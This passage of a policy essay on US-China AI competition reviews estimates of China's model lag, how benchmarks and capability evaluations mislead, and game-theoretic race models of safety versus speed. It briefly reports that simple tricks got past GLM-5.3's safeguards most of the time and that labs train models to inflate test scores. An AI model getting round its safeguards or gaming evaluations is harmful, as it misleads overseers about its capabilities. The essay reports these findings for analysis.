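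Many of the defensive measures he discusses, such as spare capacity in several places and better methods of tracing cyberattacks, would not frighten a rival much. But they are expensive and incomplete. An attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected, and private companies may resist paying for spare capacity they hope never to use.

If AI improves over several years, governments will have time to find these weak points and develop counters to new weapons. A sudden leap would leave them much less time and might confront them with weapons nobody had imagined. Preparing to ride out an attack is still a better first investment than preparing to sabotage a rival. A missile fired at the wrong data centre could start the war it was supposed to prevent, whereas backup systems and repaired networks are useful even if a government has completely misjudged its rival's progress.

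## Why neither government knows how advanced the other is

A country can prepare for a rival's breakthrough only if it has some idea how close the breakthrough is. The government wants to know how good the rival's public models are, what its laboratories have built but not released, how much computing power it has, how much its army uses AI, and how quickly it could catch up. Anyone can test the public models, but for the rest officials have to rely on chip sales, purchase notices, satellite pictures and spies.

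### How far behind China's public models are

Estimates of the Chinese lag published in 2026 mostly fall between three and nine months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives one of the shortest. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, calculated a longer one for Epoch AI. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as President Trump's AI adviser, gave one of the longest, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Two governments have also run tests. CAISI (2026), the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured the lag of a DeepSeek model, and Britain's AI Security Institute covered hacking in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

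| Who and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with public American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Sacks, June 2026 | China with the United States | 6 to 9 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, in hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
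| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with public closed models, on a general index | 93 days |

Sacks compared two countries, and Axios reports no method behind his figure. The others compared particular models. Raschka, Barry and AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Their figures are a fair guide to China only because the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they would not include a better Chinese model that its maker kept closed. American open-weight models also trail closed ones. Raschka calculated that the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi.

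The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared, and the same model can be anywhere from one to three months behind. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on September 1. Moonshot released Kimi in October, which makes the lag between one and two months, but didn't publish the weights until November 4, which makes it 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

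The estimated gap also depends on which skill is tested. In December 2026 AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking on three new simulated networks, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a model from June. That put Kimi about four months behind at its October release, a longer lag than on Raschka's general index. Raschka and Barry therefore do not really contradict each other, because they measured different models on different skills. Chinese models are not always weakest at hacking, though. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

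### Training to the test, and to a rival's answers

A test works only if the model has not already seen the questions or been trained on close equivalents. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data, and developers can train the model on similar ones until its score rises faster than the underlying skill. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

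Companies also choose which results to publish, so they can look good without cheating. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests in advance and included private ones, found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published its results, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

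Distillation, which American agencies warned about in September, also complicates the comparison. A model trained on Claude's answers may do well on the kinds of questions its developer thought to ask Claude, and less well on others. It still gains real skills that an army could use. But if a laboratory keeps its lag short partly through distillation, the lag is much better evidence of how quickly the laboratory can follow than of how it would do if it lost access to the model it was learning from.

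### What American government testers found

CAISI's first study of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests. It found the largest gap in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 74% for GPT-5. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, it was slightly ahead, with 93% against 92%.

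To estimate a single lag from such mixed results, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

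DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times better. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro should solve it about 7% of the time. CAISI got its eight-month figure by looking for the older American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the gap depends on the task. All scores are percentages:

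| Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for part of the Chrome browser | 21 | – | 41 | 57 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39 | 32 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 42 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| Fixing reported software faults | 75 | 74 | 81 | 90 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 90 | 96 | 93 |
| School mathematics contest | 96 | 96 | 96 | 98 |

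On the private programming test, the American models scored nearly twice as high. The mathematics contest no longer separates the models, and the science questions barely do, so someone who looked only at those bottom two rows would conclude that China had caught up. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private programming test. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model from December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2's release, and similar in hacking to one from February 2026.

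Kimi K3 got a more demanding test in July, described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's code and asked for exploits. Kimi never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, Kimi averaged 17 steps and the best American models 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already threaten a small, badly defended network.

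These results help settle an argument from that summer. In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that Moonshot released Kimi K3 only ten weeks later, and the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the model had cut the general gap to perhaps three to five months. Both estimates could have been right, because Kimi was much closer to the frontier in general work than in writing exploits.

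CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so a Chinese reader has some reason to be suspicious of its findings. But it publishes its methods, and its British counterpart, AISI, independently found GLM-5.2 similar to the same February model on short hacking tasks. On longer attacks, AISI found it similar to a model from November 2025. Small choices in how a model is tested also affect its scores. GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without an instruction that Z.ai recommended, and AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models.

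The reports also age quickly. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment July 8, and Moonshot announced the stronger Kimi K3 eight days later.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

A laboratory can hide a model by not releasing it, though outsiders may still hear of it from departing staff, leaks or the company's own announcements. An index of publicly available models would have missed Mythos Preview. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. The true American lead is longer than the public one if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, and shorter if they hold back less.

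Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China quite possibly had very good private models and that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. He offered no evidence of such a model. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied in effect that China lacks the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. Hamal's point makes a large hidden lead unlikely, but a shortage of chips would not stop a laboratory from keeping one good model secret for a few months.

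Chinese companies have so far mostly published their best work quickly, because releases win them users and investors. Z.ai did delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, but the company announced the delay. Beijing's draft export controls could lengthen such delays.

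Washington can study China's public models more closely than Beijing can study America's. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where Z.ai could not watch the tests or switch the model off. A Chinese tester who wants to examine Claude has to use it through accounts that Anthropic can monitor and close. Beijing can learn a good deal from the long descriptions American companies publish of their models, which include embarrassing incidents, but it has little way of knowing what the companies leave out.

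### Chips and soldiers

Chips leave more evidence than models. They appear in customs records and company accounts, and large data centres need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Customs records and company accounts miss smuggled chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said that a smuggling network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors. Counts by country also assign chips in Malaysia to Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents them.

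Military use is harder to observe because armies can run AI on closed networks and classify the results. Outsiders learn of it from purchase notices, research papers and the occasional mistake or dispute. Washington knows that researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted Meta's Llama because the researchers published papers about it. Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon gave Beijing a surprising amount of information about what the Pentagon wanted from Claude. Neither the papers nor the court case shows whether commanders trust the software or how well it would work in a war, and even the armies that own it may not know until they fight.

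Missiles are easier to count. In the Cold War, American satellites photographed Soviet silos, and the Soviets had to test new missiles in flights that American radar could follow. A missile silo has no everyday civilian use, and a count of silos stays roughly accurate for years.

A model's weights are a file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. A laboratory can copy it overnight and send it to an army base without a physical shipment. Satellite images can show the data centre that trained it, but not what the chips are running now.

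Progress in algorithms is even harder to observe. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and built it on the same base model of 700 billion parameters. In September CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking. Further training had made the base model more capable, so an analyst watching for new buildings or larger models would have missed the change. Human spies could have learned of it, but they would have had to report it within weeks for the information to be useful.

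### How quickly a rival could catch up

People usually predict how fast a laboratory will catch up from how long it took before. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of tasks that models could finish and found open models about 4.4 months behind.

The trend is unclear, and credible estimates support both the claim that China is falling behind and the claim that it is catching up. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to the list of studies in its *Open-weight models*. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months during most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and by December AISI thought the gap had broadly held.

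Past delays also occurred while Chinese companies had limited chips and the state was not trying to build AGI at any cost. They are therefore little help in predicting what would happen if Beijing concentrated the country's hardware in one project, or if the United States stopped distillation altogether. To predict either, an intelligence service would need to know what Chinese leaders will decide, and the leaders themselves may not know.

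Catching up may also matter less than it seems, because attackers can still use a model behind the frontier against a hospital that has not updated its software. Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, yet Epoch AI's researchers got it to write working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

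### Who gains from a wrong estimate

In June 2026 President Trump said that "we're beating China by a lot", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The same month, Sacks put the lead at only six to nine months. Presidents benefit from claiming success, while officials who want bigger budgets or tighter export controls benefit from saying the rival is close. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's DeepSeek results to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, claims that also suited companies selling American AI.

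Beijing has mixed incentives too. Strong models attract foreign customers and may deter attack, but Washington can cite models that look too strong as a reason to tighten the chip controls. If the models look weak, American officials can say the controls are working.

Companies have more direct reasons to impress. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Much of that value depends on what investors believe about its future models. The Chinese security firm 360 said in June that its system for finding software flaws had matched Mythos. Baptista and Chen of Reuters say nobody had independently verified that claim. American companies can point to a strong China when they ask for contracts, subsidies or lighter rules, much as Altman did in 2017.

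A company with a stake in the outcome can still publish a useful result. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and favours restricting such models, but their description of GLM-5.3 as a strong hacking model fits CAISI's ranking.

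Regulation gives companies reasons to hide how capable their models are. After Washington cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Axios suggested that American laboratories might become wary of showing their best models. A Chinese company could have the same concern if Beijing restricts exports of models with world-leading capabilities. It can already report results selectively to look better, and it could then leave out its best results to appear below the export threshold.

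### Planning for the worst

Military planners usually prepare for the worst case they consider plausible, because underestimating a rival could lose them a war, while overestimating it wastes money. Some pessimism is therefore sensible, but it also makes a rival appear stronger the less planners know about it.

Suppose China's public models trail America's by four months. In both countries, private models are three months ahead of public ones, so the true gap is also four months. Each government knows how far ahead its own private models are, but thinks the other's could be anywhere from zero to six months ahead of the public ones. Cautious planners on both sides are therefore alarmed, even without learning anything new about the other country. In Washington, they assume six months and count on a lead of only one month (4 + 3 − 6). In Beijing, they also assume six and prepare for a lag of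 seven months (4 + 6 − 3).

Caution can also accumulate as an estimate passes through a government. If an analyst, an intelligence chief and a general each subtract a month from the estimated American lead to be safe, a lead of four months becomes one, and the general may not know that the others had already allowed for error. Such estimates are hard to correct because a lack of evidence could mean either that a rival has no programme or that it has hidden one well. American officials similarly overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, until satellites let them count the missiles.

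CAISI and AISI have reduced the uncertainty about how far China's public models lag, but in this example the two planners disagree only about unreleased models. More tests of public models would not reduce that disagreement.

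## How race pressure and secrecy change the level of safety

A government has to decide how carefully to test its AI systems before using them, even when it can't tell how close its rival is. Testing takes time and uses researchers and chips that could make the systems stronger. Social scientists study this choice with race models, which are mathematical games in which competitors can give up safety for speed. These games are too simple to forecast what the US or Chinese government will do, but they show which assumptions make a race dangerous. A few of the results are counterintuitive. In some of the games, for example, the danger grows when the competitors learn more about each other.

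### A race in which safety costs performance

Most race models descend from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each competitor has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and hardware, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the competitor with the best performance builds a powerful AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that this AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that harms everyone equally. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing one.

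A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if its rival wins safely. A state with enmity 0 does not care which side wins safely, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities. The leader would like to choose full safety, but a laggard close behind could then win by being slightly less careful. How careful the leader can afford to be depends on how the laggard compares its options:

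1. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets the leader's safety × (1 − enmity).
2. If it wants to win, it has to cut its own safety to just below the leader's safety − gap. It then gets about that amount, since a winner's payoff equals its safety.
3. The laggard is indifferent when the leader's safety × (1 − enmity) = the leader's safety − gap. This simplifies to: the leader's safety = gap/enmity.

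The leader takes as much care as it can without letting the laggard overtake it, because taking less would add risk without helping it win. The leader's safety is therefore gap/enmity, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. The laggard's safety is the leader's × (1 − enmity), which is just low enough to stop the leader from taking more care.

| Enmity | Gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk of disaster |
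|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 or more | 1 | 0.1 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 or more | 1 | 0.7 | None |

With enmity 0.3, a gap one-third as large is enough for the same level of safety. In the top row, both states would do ten times better if both chose full safety, because the leader would get 1 instead of 0.1 and the laggard 0.1 instead of 0.01. But the laggard could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.91, and winning would be worth far more to it than 0.1.

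The gap in this model is the leader's lead divided by the time full precautions would take, so the same lead can produce a large or small gap. If full precautions would take six months, a four-month lead is a gap of about 0.67, and with enmity at 0.9 the leader's safety is 0.74. If they would take five years, the same lead is a gap of about 0.07, and safety falls to about 0.07. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligent system safe, so estimates of China's lag are not enough to determine how dangerous the race is.

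### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens when the competitors know less. Suppose enmity is 1 and each state's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these results:

| What the states know | Safety they choose | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 1 | None |
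| Only their own capability | Half their capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | For the leader, the gap, up to 1 | 42% |

A state may not know its own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not which approach would work.

Once each state learns its own capability, weak states cut safety to stay in contention, while strong ones give up some of their advantage to be safer. This brings their performances closer together, so a state can overtake more of the rivals it might be facing with a small cut in safety. Nearly every state is then more tempted to make that cut.

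When capabilities are secret, weak states are the most reckless, and a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. Making both capabilities public leads any two states with similar capabilities to take large risks, however strong they are. In this example, the chance that the winner's safety is below 0.25 rises from about 6% with secret capabilities to 23% with public ones.

But making capabilities public can also lower the risk. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the same formulas give an average risk of 56% when capabilities are secret and 42% when they are public. When enmity is lower, a state that knows it is behind is more willing to accept defeat.

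### Adding luck

In this model, even the smallest lead in performance guarantees victory. Research rarely works that way, since a weaker team may stumble on the right idea first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the rest of the set-up for two states but lets chance partly determine the winner. A state's probability of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−m × d)), where d is its lead in performance, m is decisiveness and e is about 2.718.

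Decisiveness measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. Each state chooses its safety to get the highest expected payoff:

own safety × own chance of winning + (1 − enmity) × rival's safety × rival's chance of winning

Including luck makes a tie less dangerous. In the original model, two states that know they are equally capable take no precautions. With luck included, the payoff above implies that each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), capped at 1. When enmity is 0.9, both are fully safe if m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 if m is 6 and to 0.04 if m is 50.

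Emery-Xu and his co-authors compared the same three levels of knowledge. A race in which states do not know even their own capability is never riskier than one in which each privately knows its own. Whether public capabilities are riskier than secret ones depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, with enmity 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public capabilities are riskier only when m is above about 6.

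The order changes because luck matters most to rivals who know they are close. In a highly decisive race, either of them can win by cutting safety very slightly. As the race becomes less decisive, the same cut barely changes the odds, so both become much more careful. States that cannot see each other's capability change their behaviour more slowly, because they were never sure that a small cut would decide the race.

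A decisiveness of 6 is not extreme, since a state with a performance lead of 0.1 would still lose about a third of the time. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests that a short lead in one technique does little to decide who wins. If AI begins to do AI research by itself and small leads grow into large ones, decisiveness could rise sharply. Publishing accurate test results might therefore make the competition safer now but more dangerous later.

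Governments' beliefs about decisiveness may matter as much as the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could persuade states to take needless risks. They gave the example of the excitement about language models in 2023, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now, but the warning still applies to a government that thinks a breakthrough is certain when it isn't.

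Both models let each state choose only once, so neither can watch the other and react. When competitors can react, secrecy can also undermine an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that could make such an agreement. The longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the more it gains by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

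### What the historical cases show

Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate their argument with four cases, one for each combination of knowledge and distance.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret capabilities** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Public capabilities** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

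In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He seems to have hoped that the United States would feel hopelessly behind and give way. He offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States believed it was behind and hurried to build more missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

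The case shows that an unproved boast can lead a rival to speed up its own program. It is less clear that proof would have stopped the United States, which was rich and had strong reason to fear a Soviet monopoly. The case also fits the model poorly, because the Air Force confidently held a false belief about its rival, whereas states in the model may lack information but never believe something false. The missile counts also don't show whether American engineers cut corners on safety.

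The space race began the same month, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US government had known of the Soviet programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority. After Sputnik he pushed the delayed Vanguard project forward. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded at the end of January 1958. A close rival's public demonstration made the United States hurry, but a failed satellite launch would not have been a global disaster.

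The missile race and the space race are difficult to separate. The rocket that carried Sputnik was a Soviet long-range missile, so the launch gave Washington public evidence about both technologies. Here the missile race serves as an example of secrecy and a large gap, and the space race as an example of publicity and a small one, though another historian could reasonably classify them differently.

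South Africa put secrecy ahead of speed in its nuclear weapons programme. It assembled its first weapon in 1979, had built five more by 1990, and then dismantled them. Because other countries did not know how far it had got, the programme did not set off a race. But there might have been no race even without the secrecy. South Africa's neighbours had little chance of building a bomb and the superpowers were decades ahead, so it is odd to count this as a case where the gap between rivals was small.

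Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for civilian nuclear technology. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the skills to try for a bomb but knew that everyone could see how far behind they were. North Korea tried anyway, which Emery-Xu and his co-authors attribute to high enmity. The treaty's rewards and the threat of punishment for breaking it also help explain why others held back.

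The Manhattan Project is an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to predict when it could have a bomb. It concealed its work and spent far more to build one quickly. In July 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had once feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

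Teller's colleagues had calculated that the first atomic test was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. The timing of the test is harder to explain, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier, and in a race model a competitor with no rival left chooses full safety. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and a project that employed so many people was hard to stop. A government may keep taking risks after the rival that first justified them is gone.

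### When the state that is behind takes the gamble

In the original model, rivals are dangerous only when the race between them is close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a more complicated pattern because its model lets states wait. Each state learns about the technology over time. In every period it can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The strongest version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

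In a simplified example, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. Its enmity is how bad it considers losing, on a scale where a disaster is 1. The expected harm is 0.1 + 0.6 × enmity if it deploys and equal to its enmity if it waits, so it would gamble if its enmity is above 0.25. If its technology is so poor that it has only a 5% chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, it would gamble only if its enmity is above about 0.67.

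In the full model, a laggard also has some chance of catching up, which gives it a reason to wait. If it does catch up, it can use a well-understood version and perform as well at less risk, so a tie can be safer than a gap. The most dangerous laggard hates losing and is good enough to win by cutting corners, but is too far behind to expect to win carefully. A laggard that is much further behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can be patient.

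*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. People playing a game do not face the military and political pressures that governments do, but the result is some behavioural evidence that the temptation is real and not just a product of the mathematical models.

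Improving safety can also backfire in this model. In one example with enmity 0.3, neither state ever deploys its strongest version if the risk of disaster from doing so is above about 20%, and both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start using a system they had been avoiding. Further improvements would then lower the overall risk again. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances in powerful weapons until they add up to a larger one. This reasoning applies only if states were avoiding the dangerous version, and at high enmity they may already be deploying it.

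### Whether a wide lead buys safety

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued for widening the American lead. The company wrote that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Without them, it expected a close race in which companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would be afraid to regulate. It also noted that, as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead.

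The original race model supports part of this argument. If enmity stays the same, the leader can be more careful when its lead is wider. The policy would also help Anthropic's business, but that does not make the reasoning wrong.

Widening the gap may also raise enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, which gives the leader a safety level of 0.6. If new chip controls widen the gap to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5. A wider gap raises safety only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

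If the two states' enmities differ, the leader's level of safety depends on the laggard's enmity, because the laggard's temptation to overtake limits how cautious the leader can be. The caution of American laboratories would then depend on how much Beijing fears an American victory. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American models dominate the world economy, and Washington gains leverage over China on AI governance and trade. The company says it hopes for peaceful relations and respects the Chinese people, but Chinese leaders who took the scenario seriously would still have good reason to fear losing.

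In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. He expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, especially if governments later wanted to use features built into chips to check that each side was keeping an agreement. He accepts that the controls might be justified despite this harm but thinks their supporters should acknowledge it.

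Ding quotes Armstrong and his co-authors in support, but the quoted passage is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead. Their formula supports Anthropic's position on the lead. Ding's point about cooperation is stronger, because Beijing has called earlier chip controls containment and responded with its own restrictions.

Stafford and his co-authors also caution that if China fell from a few months behind to a year or two, it might give up on the race, or it might become the capable, frustrated laggard that gambles. The outcome would depend on how good its second-best technology was and how badly it wanted to avoid losing. They advise against focusing mainly on changing the size of the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

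One way to reduce enmity is to promise the loser a share of the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the original race model, though for companies and not states. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the winner must give half the prize to causes that both sides value as highly as winning. This effectively lowers enmity to 0.45 and, with a gap of 0.45, raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1. A state would find this promise harder to make than a company, because nobody could force a newly dominant power to pay.

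### What the race models leave out

In all these models, a competitor gives up performance to gain safety, but some safety work improves both. Training an AI to follow instructions reliably makes it less hazardous and more useful, since a commander has little use for a weapon that may attack the wrong target. In the original model, if each unit of safety reduced performance by half as much, the leader would choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. Finding safety methods that reduce performance less would therefore relieve some of the race pressure, even if neither government trusted the other any more than before. Unlike a small improvement in one dangerous weapon, such methods would let competitors be careful without falling behind.

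The basic models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, although in reality both countries test and release powerful systems. When Emery-Xu and his co-authors made the loser's safety count too, the race became more dangerous. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so it takes fewer of them. The safety that states choose falls by up to 45% when they don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally.

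In the original model, adding teams usually increases the danger. With enmity at 0.9 and publicly known capabilities between 0 and 0.9, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies. When more companies divide the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. With enough competitors, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

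Competition between companies can also slow them down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that a company may rush to be first, but may also wait for its rivals to discover the dangers. Waiting is attractive when much of what one company learns is useful to the others.

This matters for Anthropic's argument because its closest competitors are American. A two-year lead over China would give it no extra time against OpenAI or Google, and each company could still fear losing customers to the others if it spent another month testing. For the lead to improve safety, the US government would probably have to impose the same precautions on all the leading American laboratories. Those precautions would use up some of the lead, and the government would have to accept that loss in return for the extra safety.

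## Whether racing is the rational choice for both states

The race models above mostly assume that both states are already competing, and predict how careful each will be. But a government could also choose not to race. People who favour racing usually dismiss this option because they think each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Critics reply that the United States and China are closer to a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

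### How one number separates the two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal gets a suspect a lighter sentence whatever the other one does, so both betray, although both would be better off if they both stayed silent.

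The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, comes from a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best by staying if he expects the others to stay, and by going after a rabbit if he expects them to leave. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race, because countries could gain more by cooperating. Most writers on superintelligence instead base the comparison on the risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides.

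In a simplified example, the size of that catastrophe determines which game two states are playing. Suppose the states are equal, and each can race to superintelligence or pause for long enough to make it safe. The winner takes everything, worth 1, and a state that loses safely gets 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to win but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × the harm from a catastrophe. If both race, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is still 15%.

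If a catastrophe costs 1, it is as much worse than losing as winning is better. One state's payoffs are then:

| Cost of catastrophe: 1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| **Race** | 0.70 | 0.28 |

Racing pays more in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If a catastrophe costs 4, the payoffs change:

| Cost of catastrophe: 4 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
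|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.60 |
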